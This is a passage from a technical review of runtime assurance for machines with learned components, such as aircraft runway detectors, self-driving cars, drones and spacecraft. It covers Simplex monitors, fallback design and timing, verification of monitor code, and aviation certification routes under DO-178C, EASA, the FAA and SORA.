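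2. The monitor reads trusted sensors and works out where the command would take the machine.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from there, a switch passes the command on.
4. If not, the switch passes on the fallback's command instead.
5. Once the machine is well inside the safe region, the monitor may return control to the untrusted controller.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one. The simpler one is based on the 747's controller, which had been in use for over 25 years. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

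Engineers must verify that faults in the untrusted component cannot corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted parts always run on time, and that they work correctly despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate. A monitor that shares a processor with a large neural network might not run on time if the network uses all the computing time.

The runway detector does not fit this design well because step 2 requires trusted sensors, and the detector is itself meant to supply the aircraft's position. Without another accurate source of position, the monitor can flag a suspicious image or box but cannot check whether the aircraft is still on a safe path.

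### Switching early enough

A machine that is obeying every safety rule may still be unable to avoid a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) therefore defines a state as safe only if the controller can keep the machine within the rules from then on. The paper gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is allowed because it has not hit the wall, but it is not safe because braking cannot prevent the crash.

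One way to test this is to simulate the fallback on board. Let h(x) be a number that is negative when state x breaks a rule, such as the distance left before the wall. Let φ(θ) be the predicted state after θ seconds of the fallback. The current state is safe if

h(φ(θ)) ≥ 0 for every θ from 0 to T, and φ(T) is a state in which the fallback can keep the machine safe indefinitely.

For a car, the fallback's final state might be standing still. The computer uses a model to predict how much time it has left to act, and it can overestimate that time if the model doesn't account for a wet road.

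The monitor's own delay matters too. A car at speed v that brakes at a constant rate a after a delay t needs

d = vt + v²/(2a)

metres to stop. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), with braking of 5 metres per second squared, the braking alone takes 62.5 metres. Suppose the monitor receives ten images a second and a stationary obstacle comes into view 75 metres ahead:

| Images the monitor needs | Delay | Distance to stop | Result |
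|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 65 m | Stops 10 m short |
| 3 | 0.3 s | 70 m | Stops 5 m short |
| 10 | 1 s | 87.5 m | Hits the obstacle at about 40 km/h |

Waiting for ten images adds 25 metres to the stopping distance. A monitor that needs ten images may score better on a dataset, because it has more evidence and raises fewer false alarms, but it would prevent no collisions in this scene. A monitor that catches only 90% of the errors from a single image would be safer. The figures exclude computation time and the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

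A team that needs all ten images can limit the car to about 82 km/h so that it can stop within 75 metres despite the delay. The car could also ease off the accelerator at the first suspicious image and brake hard only after several more. This would make an early false alarm less disruptive.

### Predicting whether a mission can still succeed

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, ran into the problem of late detection in simulated missions. They gave a car faulty commands that caused no collision but made it skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of its fuel budget. Their monitor predicts the car's movement and its mission progress several steps ahead, and replaces a command if any predicted state breaks a driving or mission rule. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane. Each method had 108 runs:

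| What the monitor checked | Runs with a mission fault detected | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 44% |
| Driving safety only, with a Simplex design | 0% | 44% |
| Mission rules, in the current state | 41% | 44% |
| Driving and mission rules, in predicted states | 59% | 73% |

The monitor in the third row, which checked the current state, detected many faults but saved no missions because it was usually too late to recover by then. The zero in the second row is expected, since that monitor had no mission rules to check. Even with the best monitor, more than a quarter of missions failed. The runs used only three random seeds and three checkpoint layouts in a simple highway simulator.

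### The ASTM practice for aircraft

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name "Simplex" to a 1998 paper and the use of "run time assurance" for the Simplex design to a 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM International turned the idea into a practice for unmanned aircraft, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior*. The 2021 revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), may also apply to some parts of crewed aircraft. ASTM lists it as the active edition.

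The practice names four trusted components: a safety monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions (the fallbacks) and an *input manager*. The input manager checks data before the others use it. It might reject a compass reading of 400 degrees or a position that disagrees with the aircraft's recent speed.

Designers set two limits. Crossing the outer limit means the system has failed. Crossing the inner limit triggers the fallback, so the distance between the two must leave room for the whole recovery, from the sensor reading to the end of the manoeuvre. The fallback starts too late if the inner limit is too close to the outer one, but false alarms increase if it is too far away. ASTM recommends setting an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*.

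The designer must also work out the conditions in which the protection exists:

coverage = (conditions that at least one monitor handles) ∩ (conditions that at least one fallback handles)

The aircraft may use the system only where both the monitor and the fallback work. This requirement could change the limits in the runway experiment, which allowed the detector to operate as close as 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. On a 3-degree path, the aircraft is then about 8 metres up and sinking at 3.7 metres per second. If the monitor takes half a second to respond and the aircraft needs two more seconds to level off, the aircraft descends about 5.5 metres before it starts to climb. The monitor would still work at that distance, but the fallback might not, so the team would have to increase the minimum distance.

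Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted components (the monitor, switch and fallback) need the same assurance level as the function they protect. If a failure of the landing function could be catastrophic, all three need the highest level. Developers can then change the learned component without repeating all the approval work, which is the main commercial attraction of runtime assurance. ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed component.

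### Adjusting a command instead of replacing it

Sudden switching can be disruptive, especially for a machine that often operates near its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that instead mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's. The system simulates the fallback continuously, as described above, and sets the mix with a number λ between 0 and 1. At 0 the pilot has full control, at 1 the fallback does, and λ rises as the aircraft approaches a limit.

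In 14 test scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16, a human pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, acceleration and location, and the system kept the aircraft within them every time. This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, but 14 successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. The tests relied on quantities the aircraft could measure directly, so they did not address errors in a camera-based detector.

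Spacecraft researchers use a related method, the *control barrier function*, to keep one craft from hitting another during docking or inspection. Let h be the distance to a keep-out zone around the target. The filter requires

rate of change of h ≥ −γh,

where γ is a constant that the designer chooses. With γ = 0.01 per second, the craft may approach at 1 metre per second when it is 100 metres from the zone, but at only 0.1 metres per second when it is 10 metres away. If the controller proposes something faster, the filter finds the smallest change that satisfies the rule. The thrusters must be strong enough to slow the craft at the required rate, or the rule guarantees nothing.

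*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) turns European Space Agency guidelines for close operations into such filters. In the paper's simulations, a spacecraft approaches a tumbling object, matches its rotation and grasps it with a robot arm. Separate filters govern the craft's movement, its orientation and the arm. For example, they keep the craft inside a cone-shaped approach corridor and stop the arm from hitting the craft. The filters maintained safety at various tumbling rates. *Safe Multi-agent Satellite Servicing with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites earlier runtime assurance studies of docking and inspection, including one in which a neural network learned to inspect another craft by trial and error.

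Mixed and adjusted commands don't quite fit the ASTM practice, which requires the switch to output commands from exactly one source at a time. A team using such commands on an aircraft would probably have to agree with the aviation authority on how to adapt the practice.

### When the fallback is the hazard

No fallback is safe in every situation:

| Fallback | Usually safe when | Hazardous when |
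|---|---|---|
| A car stops in its lane | Traffic is slow and other drivers can see the car | The car is on a motorway, just past a bend or on a railway crossing |
| A drone lands where it is | The ground below is open and empty | People, traffic or water are below |
| A balancing robot cuts power to its motors | The robot is sitting or hanging from a support | The robot is standing near people or on stairs |
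| A spacecraft enters safe mode | The craft is coasting far from other objects | The craft is approaching another one or firing its engine to enter orbit |

*Safe mode* typically turns a spacecraft's solar panels towards the Sun, shuts down nonessential equipment and waits for instructions from Earth. A craft that does this 20 metres from its target while closing at 0.1 metres per second will hit it 200 seconds later. A better fallback for docking is a short push away from the target. Planners can also choose an approach path that misses the target if the thrusters stop. During an engine firing to enter orbit around a planet, stopping can make the mission fail, so finishing the manoeuvre on a backup computer may be safer.

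An emergency stop designed for a factory arm does not suit every machine. When the power is cut, brakes can lock the arm's joints, but a two-legged robot needs power to balance. Its fallback might be to crouch or sit before the motors switch off, which takes time and requires working balance sensors.

A fallback can also fail for the same reason that triggered it. If a drone's monitor rejects the camera's output because the lens is dirty, the drone can no longer use a landing procedure that relies on the same camera to look for people. ASTM requires the fallback to use only trusted data and to be ready when the monitor selects it. It allows several fallbacks, with a rule for selecting among them, such as choosing the one with the lowest risk. A car might pull onto the hard shoulder if its side sensors are working and otherwise stop in its lane.

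### Handing over to a person

A person can serve as the fallback under the ASTM practice, but people are often slow or unavailable. Hobbs and colleagues describe a 2016 flight in which a runtime assurance system protected an F-16 from its human controller, a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft dived and lost more than 9,000 feet in under 10 seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, the automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

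Handing control to a person is realistic when the machine can stay safe for longer than the person needs to understand the situation and act. A drone with enough battery can hover while its operator looks at the video, and a robot arm can hold still. But if a driver needs five seconds to look up and take the wheel, a car moving at 25 metres per second travels 125 metres before the driver can brake. During those five seconds the car would otherwise depend on a component that the monitor has just rejected, so it needs an automatic fallback even when a driver will take over.

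Whether the pilot can act as the fallback for the runway detector depends on the aircraft's distance from the runway. The pilot has more than a minute to check the instruments and take over at 3 nautical miles, but only about two seconds at 0.08 nautical miles. A safety analysis that relies on the pilot should therefore give the distance at which the pilot can no longer take over, and assume that the pilot has seen hundreds of uneventful landings and may not be watching closely.

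### Letting the monitor use the learned component's output

Simple monitors often intervene too much because they use so little information. *Perception Simplex*, a design for self-driving cars, has a laser-based obstacle detector that uses geometry instead of learning. The detector provably finds any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If the car's neural network misses such an obstacle, the car stops. But the detector has no information about where the lanes are, so the car may also stop for something harmless beside the road.

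*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the trusted monitor use the lane markings detected by the neural network. The car still brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, but it only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane and ignores anything further away. The usual objection is that safety standards prohibit a trusted monitor from relying on untrusted information, because an error in the network could then disable the monitor too.

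The researchers answer this by restricting which outputs the monitor may use:

- It may use an output that is *independent* of the function it protects, meaning that neither feeds into the other. They place lane detection in this group.
- It may not use an output that feeds into the protected function, because one error could then mislead both the network and the monitor.
- It may not use an output that depends on the protected function. The mathematical model does not cover such loops.

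They prove that if only obstacle detection fails, the monitor still prevents the error from causing an unsafe action. The proof assumes that lane detection is working. If both fail, the new design is riskier than Perception Simplex. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error makes the car act unsafely, f₂ the same for a missed obstacle when no monitor intervenes, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the monitor. When both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe action is

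- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex, and
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no monitor.

With f₁ = 0.1 and the other two at 0.5, these come to 10%, 32.5% and 55%. The researchers consider this case outside both designs' guarantees, because a car that cannot find its lane is already in danger.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the team made the network miss a stationary obstacle in the next lane. The car completed 7 of 10 runs with Synergistic Simplex and 1 of 10 with Perception Simplex. No car hit the obstacle, even without a monitor, so this test measured unnecessary stops. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unmonitored car crashed in all 10 runs, while both monitored cars stopped every time.

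Instead of triggering an immediate stop, the monitor can also send the missed obstacle's location to the planning software and request a new plan. The driving network in CARLA could not accept such requests, so the team tested replanning in another simulator, nuPlan, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No single system has yet demonstrated replanning together with the part tested in CARLA.

The team's definition of independence is the weak point. In the experiment, one neural network produced both the lane markings and the obstacle detections from the same sensor data. Neither output feeds into the other, so they count as independent, but glare or an unfamiliar road could cause errors in both at once. The car might then miss an obstacle and place it in the wrong lane. The proof also assumes stationary obstacles and working sensors. A motorway with separated traffic fits these assumptions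 better than a city street where pedestrians cross.

### Proving that the code matches the specification

Engineers still need evidence that a trusted monitor's own software is correct. NASA uses the language *Copilot* to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. As in RTLola, an engineer describes each quantity as a stream of values and writes conditions that trigger a response. Copilot translates this description into C code that small onboard computers can run. The generated code has no loops and uses a fixed amount of memory, which removes many causes of failure.

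The translation could still introduce errors, so Scott, Perez and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which checks each generated program against its original description (*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation*, 2025). Their simplest example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 21. The generated C program stores the five temperatures in an array and overwrites the oldest with each new reading.

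The tool proves three things:

1. Both versions start with the same values, here five temperatures of 19.5 degrees.
2. If the two versions match at any moment, they still match after the next reading, whatever that reading is.
3. Both trigger the same responses with the same values.

By induction, the two versions then match forever. The tool divides the proof into small logical statements, 49 for the thermostat, and passes them to an automatic solver. Building the tool took just under a year and exposed several bugs in Copilot. In one, the C program gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0, as Copilot defines it.

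NASA's Langley Research Center flew monitors checked in this way on drones. The monitors warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite navigation signal, before they occurred. Besides the proof, the safety evidence for those flights included randomised tests showing that the monitors did not crash and used bounded time and memory. These tests were necessary because a program can compute the right answer too late.

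The proof relies on other software being correct, including the solver and the compiler that turns C into machine instructions. By default, the tool does not analyse the rounding of decimal numbers and checks only that both versions perform the same operations in the same order. Scott and colleagues consider these compromises reasonable for the cost and list them for auditors to examine.

### A correct monitor can check the wrong thing

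Such a proof cannot show that the specification is right. If a faulty sensor reports 38.2 degrees once, the thermostat's average jumps from 19.5 to 23.2 and the heating turns off. The C program does exactly what the engineer specified, but the engineer may have wanted it to ignore a single strange reading. In the runway experiment, a proof could show that the ODD monitor correctly compares six numbers with their limits, but the monitor would still accept an approach in thick fog.

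Validation needs different evidence from verification. The team has to trace the monitor's rule to a hazard, test it on errors that resemble those in service, and confirm that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. Most of this is straightforward for a rule such as "the drone must stay inside this area", because the rule describes the hazard itself. A rule that limits an image's brightness or a network's activations is only indirectly related to the hazard, and the strength of that relationship has to be estimated statistically.

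A learned monitor makes the problem worse because, under the ASTM practice, it needs the same assurance level as the component it protects, but engineers cannot trace its requirements to lines of code either. A second learned monitor to check the first would have the same problem. Using the original network's confidence score does not help either. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) point out in *GURU* that a model's confidence shares all of the model's blind spots.

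A team can still use a learned monitor without relying on it for the safety guarantee. A simple monitor with fixed rules enforces the final limit, and the learned monitor may request the fallback earlier but may not cancel an intervention. If the learned monitor misses an error, the system is no less safe than it would be without that monitor. False alarms from the learned monitor still matter, and the team also has to find a simple rule strict enough to provide the guarantee. For the runway detector, that rule would probably need an independent position measurement accurate enough to tell when the aircraft is leaving a safe path.

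## Meeting aviation requirements for aircraft and drones

Aviation authorities approve aircraft and their equipment, so they would assess a runway monitor as one piece of software in a landing system, not on its own. The applicant would have to show that both the monitor and the detector had been developed with enough rigour. Existing development standards suit a simple monitor much better than the detector.

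### What DO-178C requires

DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software. The FAA accepts it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts it as ED-12C. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Level D, for minor failures, has 26 objectives, two of which need independent verification. Companion standards cover the whole system (ARP4754B), the safety assessment (ARP4761A) and electronic hardware (DO-254).

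At level A, developers write high-level requirements and refine them until a programmer can code directly from them. Every requirement must trace to code, and all code must trace back to a requirement. If tests based on the requirements don't run all the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

Level A also has the strictest coverage measure, *modified condition/decision coverage*. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The wheels-up warning described earlier has two conditions:

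warning = (altitude < 500 feet) AND (wheels not down)

Tests at 499 and 501 feet with the wheels up show that altitude matters. Level A requires a third test, at 499 feet with the wheels down, to show that the wheels matter too. In general, a decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. The ODD monitor in the runway experiment compares each of six numbers with two limits, so it has 12 conditions and needs at least 13 tests, which a small team could easily manage.

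### Where neural networks do not fit

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE compared these standards with machine learning in its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). Three engineers from Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace summarise the problems: Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe mismatches that include these:

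| Subject | What the standards assume | What happens with a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Engineers write down the intended behaviour in full | Much of the behaviour comes from the training data |
| Traceability | A reviewer can link each piece of code to a requirement | Nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement |
| Structural coverage | Code that no test has run points to a gap | One test case can produce 100% coverage |
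| Data | Requirements define the function, and data play a smaller part | Missing or wrongly labelled data can cause unintended behaviour |
| Deployment | The program that engineers verify is the one that flies | Training uses powerful computers, and the aircraft runs a converted copy |

A team could still follow DO-178C fully for the program that runs the network. That program mostly multiplies and adds numbers, so engineers can write requirements for the arithmetic, trace them to code and test every line. The program could meet level A requirements even if the network misplaced the runway in one image out of five.

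The statement also raises the problem of connecting learned components to conventional systems. An autopilot is designed for sensors that either give a reading within a known tolerance or report a failure. A network that is usually right but sometimes wrong with high confidence does not reliably do either. A monitor is partly an attempt to make the network behave like such a sensor.

### EASA's learning assurance

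EASA's concept paper on machine learning (Issue 02, 2024) sets out *learning assurance*, planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down the left side and tests up the right. EASA adds a second V for data and training, making a W. The conventional process continues around the data and training work.

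The applicant defines the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component separately from the operating conditions of the whole system. The ODD is usually narrower and can include sensor properties, such as brightness or blur from vibration. Experts then review the range set for each condition and how the ranges depend on each other.

**Data.** The applicant writes requirements for the data's origin, accuracy, labels and coverage of the ODD. One way to check coverage is to divide each operating condition into ranges and count the examples in every combination. The runway experiment's ODD monitor used six measured conditions. Five ranges for each would give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and with only 6,410 training images, at least 59% would be empty. Three ranges for each would give 729 combinations, with about nine images per combination on average. Whether the dataset looks complete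 therefore depends on the choice of ranges, and EASA accepts that this assessment needs a lot of expert judgement.

Counting the conditions a dataset covers is also a poor way to check what its images contain, because nobody can list every possible background. EASA suggests a function that estimates whether a dataset comes from the intended distribution. This function does much the same job as an out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor, but before the flight.

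**Independent test data.** Developers need separate sets for training, validation and testing. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share data with the other two and should ideally come from real operation, with synthetic data to fill gaps. Dario and colleagues kept the runways in their sets separate but tested only on synthetic images, so they met only the first of these conditions. If poor test results lead developers to change the model, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

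**Generalisation.** EASA asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. Statistical learning theory offers one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than

√{ [ d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ) ] / N }

where N is the number of training examples and d, the *VC dimension*, measures how complicated a pattern the model can fit. For d = 1,000 and δ = 5%, a gap of one percentage point requires about 124 million independent examples. For d = 1 million, it requires 124 billion. EASA concedes that such limits are often too loose for large neural networks unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data.

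A limit based on the test set avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model's complexity. For n independent test examples, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

error in service ≤ error in the test + √[ ln(1/δ) / 2n ]

with the same probability. The runway detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images, so its error rate would be at most 22.8% at 95% confidence. If the 79 runways are the independent trials, the limit is about 34%. Both figures apply only to further images from the same source, which here means more synthetic images. For very low error rates, the 3/n rule gives a tighter limit.

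**Model verification.** The applicant measures the final model's performance on the test set and checks that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, do not greatly change its output anywhere in the ODD. Tests must also include adverse conditions, OOD inputs and inputs chosen to cause errors. A separate objective covers the stability of training, because a model that changes greatly when a few training images change is hard to trust.

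**Implementation.** Developers usually convert a trained network to run on a flight computer, for example by storing its numbers less precisely. They have to show that the conversion has not harmed the network, and measure its memory use and longest possible computing time. The converted network may produce slightly different activations, so the team in the runway experiment would have to retest or refit the box monitor.

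The guidance rules out learning during operation. Britain's military aviation regulator, the MAA (2025), also recommends that early applications use fixed models within a defined operational design domain (ODD).

### Can a monitor reduce what the model must show?

EASA treats monitoring as part of the learned component's requirements. The applicant has to write requirements for monitoring the ODD, monitoring performance, detecting OOD inputs and recording data. The recordings support both in-service safety assessment and accident investigations.

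*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* reproduces two further objectives from EASA's 2021 guidance, which cover *safety risk mitigation*. Under these objectives, the applicant decides whether the evidence from learning assurance and explainability is sufficient, and adds mitigation if it is not. A monitor with a fallback is an obvious form of mitigation, and it can compensate for some of the evidence about the model that nobody can provide.

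Under the conventional system standard, if a catastrophe can happen only when two independent parts both go wrong, one part can be at assurance level A and the other as low as level C. The detection model's level might therefore be lowered to C if the monitor and fallback are at level A.

EASA currently appears not to accept a monitor as grounds for lowering a learned component's assurance level. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will initially accept only applications in which the learned component contains no level A or B items, and it gives no reduction merely because the component is part of a larger system. An applicant who wants a reduction because of a monitor would have to raise this with EASA before basing a design on it.

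The runway monitors would not qualify for the reduction anyway. The OOD and OMS monitors are not independent of the detector because they use its camera image or its activations. Their limits also come from training data. The ODD monitor could probably reach level A, but it missed 77% of the detector's errors.

### From objectives to monitors in NASA's taxiing study

He and Schumann applied EASA's objectives to a drone that steers itself along a runway's centreline. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the drone's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller steers using both estimates. All the tests ran in the X-Plane flight simulator. Each run took about three minutes, so the researchers used a statistical model to pick the most informative runs, especially those near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

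They then turned the results into rules for a monitor. The study does not match each rule to a single objective, but the connections are fairly clear:

| EASA objective | What the analysis found | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Define the inputs that the data must cover | The training runs did not include an aircraft entering halfway down the runway | Stay within the conditions covered by training |
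| Assess the safety of the system | From some starting positions and headings, the aircraft could stray more than 40 feet from the centreline | Start only inside the mapped safe region |
| Evaluate the trained model | Two networks each did better on a different side of the centreline | Use the better network for the current side |
| Show that the model generalises | A network trained on 9 a.m. images did badly after 2 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow fell on the runway | Operate only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. |
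| Mitigate the remaining risk | One network was less sensitive to dirt on certain parts of the lens | Switch networks when dirt appears there, and use the fallback if neither is suitable |

This shows well how a test result can become a monitoring requirement, but some of the rules need more work. The time limit is a proxy for the shadow's position, which also depends on the season and the runway's direction. The limit also still allows half an hour of operation after performance starts to drop.

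Another rule raises an alarm if the aircraft is near the right edge and keeps pointing further right for more than about ten seconds. The monitor gets the aircraft's position and heading from the neural network. If the network wrongly reports that the aircraft is on the centreline, the rule does not raise an alarm. Satellite navigation supplies the starting position and speed, but the rule does not use it to check the aircraft's position during the run.

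He and Schumann report no catch rate or false-alarm rate for the monitor, so an authority could not yet judge its effect on risk. They also equate EASA's Level 1 with the lowest levels of SAE's scale for driving automation, but the two scales are separate.

### Where the European rules stand

EASA's AI levels describe how authority is divided between the system and people, not how dangerous a failure would be. AI assists a person at Level 1, acts together with a person who oversees it at Level 2, and operates with little or no human intervention at Level 3. A person can override the system at Level 3A but not at Level 3B. A runway detector would be at Level 1 if it only displayed guidance, at Level 2 if it steered the autopilot under a pilot's supervision, and at Level 3 on an aircraft where nobody could intervene.

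The concept paper is guidance, but EASA already applies it to certification projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements written for a product that the ordinary rules do not cover. EASA is also preparing binding rules, because the European Union's AI Act requires aviation law to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets out general requirements for AI that assists people or works with them.

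In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be. The proposal would also require organisations to define performance indicators and keep monitoring for deviations after approval. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to any wording that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. It considers AI systems unsuitable for such use if nobody can trace their decisions.

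The comment period for NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. EASA had not published its responses by September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to individual areas such as aircraft design. Unmanned Airspace reported that this proposal was due in 2026, but it had not been published by September.

EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June and took comments until 12 August. The proposal adds Level 3 systems, symbolic AI and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns by trial and error.

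The industry standard is also late. ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, will cover, up to level C, models that are trained on labelled examples and then fixed. Its first SAE ballot, in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and SAE International and EUROCAE then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would need are due on 30 June 2027.

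A team with a runway detector can therefore prepare most of its evidence now, using Issue 02. But if a failure of the detector could be catastrophic, neither Issue 02 nor the first edition of ED-324 provides a way to approve it at the required level.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that finished learning before deployment from AI that continues to learn, and starts with low-risk uses of the first kind. For anything new, the FAA and the applicant agree on how to show compliance and record the agreement in an *issue paper*.

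Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper on how this evidence can satisfy the rules for several types of equipment. The network had to meet the full assurance requirements even though it was a small part of a larger program.

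The issue paper approves a method of showing compliance but does not approve a product. It also has little bearing on runway detection. Collins used the network to replace a slow conventional algorithm, which can supply the right answer for as many test inputs as the team wants, but nothing comparable exists for photographs of runways.

In Europe, Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that systems that warn of a runway overrun would likely be approved first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work lists guidance, proposed rules and research projects, but no approved product.

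The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft concentrates on how developers build a model. The FAA wants more evidence about the finished model itself, including:

- how closely its outputs match the expected ones;
- how it behaves inside and outside its ODD;
- its expected error in service, and the statistical confidence in that figure;
- how much its output changes when the input changes slightly;
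- whether the data cover all valid inputs.

This suits monitor developers fairly well. A monitor that rejects inputs from outside the ODD directly limits one kind of behaviour that concerns the FAA, and its developers can measure how well it does so.

FAA-sponsored research is also exploring the *Overarching Properties* as an alternative to DO-178C's long list of objectives. An applicant argues that the product has three properties. *Intent* means the specified behaviour is what the users need. *Correctness* means the product does what the specification says under foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means any part of the product that the specification doesn't require does no unacceptable harm.

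*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a hypothetical level A system that uses three cameras to line an aircraft up with the runway after touchdown. It links hazards for the whole aircraft to requirements for the neural network and to the evidence each requirement needs. The work addresses level A, which the other routes exclude, but it is not FAA policy, and the researchers say it needs more development before it is robust and practical.

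### Reusing old standards or writing new ones

Some people in the industry see little need for new standards. One speaker quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that engineers should verify a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whether it uses a neural network or ordinary software. One advantage of reusing the existing process is that companies and authorities already know it. The Collins project also shows that the process can accommodate a simple network if both sides agree on extra evidence.

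Bezzecchi and colleagues want to keep the existing standards for systems, software and hardware, but support adding ED-324 as a layer between them to cover data, training and model verification. Their main argument is that without a common standard, a manufacturer may have to prepare different evidence for the FAA and EASA, which could make the technology too expensive to use. They propose joint pilot projects and more use of the existing agreement under which the two authorities recognise each other's findings.

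The case for a new layer of assurance is stronger than the case for reusing existing methods. Testers can't cover all the behaviour of a camera-based feature in an open environment, so they can't judge it by behaviour alone. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning states that assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Reuse makes more sense for a monitor with simple, fixed rules.

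### Drones: approving the operation

Approval for an airliner starts with the aircraft's design, while approval for most higher-risk drone flights in Europe starts with the planned operation. A small drone over an empty field can fail without hurting anyone, so it needs less evidence of safety than the same drone over a town.

The usual method is the *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities called JARUS. In version 2.5, the operator works through these steps:

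1. Find the ground risk from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below.
2. Reduce it for measures such as a parachute, if there is enough evidence that they work.
3. Find the risk of meeting other aircraft in the airspace.
4. Combine the two into a level from I to VI, called the *SAIL*.
5. Meet the safety objectives for that level, and show that the drone will not stray into riskier areas nearby.

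A drone 2.5 metres across that can fly at 30 metres per second has a ground risk of 5 over an area with fewer than 500 people per square kilometre. A parachute with a medium level of evidence lowers this to 4, which in airspace with little other traffic results in SAIL III. The tolerable rate of losing control is then about one in 1,000 flight hours, and each higher SAIL lowers it about tenfold. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control would support the SAIL III rate, compared with 3 billion hours for the strictest airliner target. Ten drones flying five hours a day would reach 3,000 hours in 60 days.

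This makes drones a much more realistic first use for a research-stage monitor. However, the 3,000 hours are evidence about the whole drone. If the learned component rarely fails in that time, the hours may provide almost no evidence about the monitor.

SORA rates each safety measure by its safety benefit or the evidence for that benefit, whichever is weaker. A landing monitor that would prevent most injuries but has only been tested on a dataset therefore gets little credit. A geofence, which keeps the drone inside a set area, is easier to justify because it can use position sensors and fixed rules. The drone's design matters more at higher assurance levels (SAILs). In the European Union, EASA generally checks the design at SAIL IV, and SAIL V and VI require a certified design.

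In the United States, Part 107, the ordinary rules for drones under 55 pounds, requires someone to keep the drone in sight. Flying beyond sight requires a waiver or another form of FAA approval. In August 2025, the FAA proposed Part 108 to replace much of this case-by-case approval. The proposal covers drones up to 1,320 pounds flying at or below 400 feet. It would require permits for lower-risk operations and certificates for higher-risk ones. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet FAA-accepted standards instead of getting a conventional type certificate. A final rule can differ from its proposal, so applicants need to follow the rules in force.

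Under that approach, the accepted standards would largely determine what a manufacturer has to show about a monitor. ASTM's practice for runtime assurance is a natural candidate for the monitor, switch and fallback, but it does not cover how to collect training data or verify a neural network. A manufacturer whose drone depends on a learned landing detector would still need something like EASA's learning assurance for the detector.

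## Meeting road vehicle requirements

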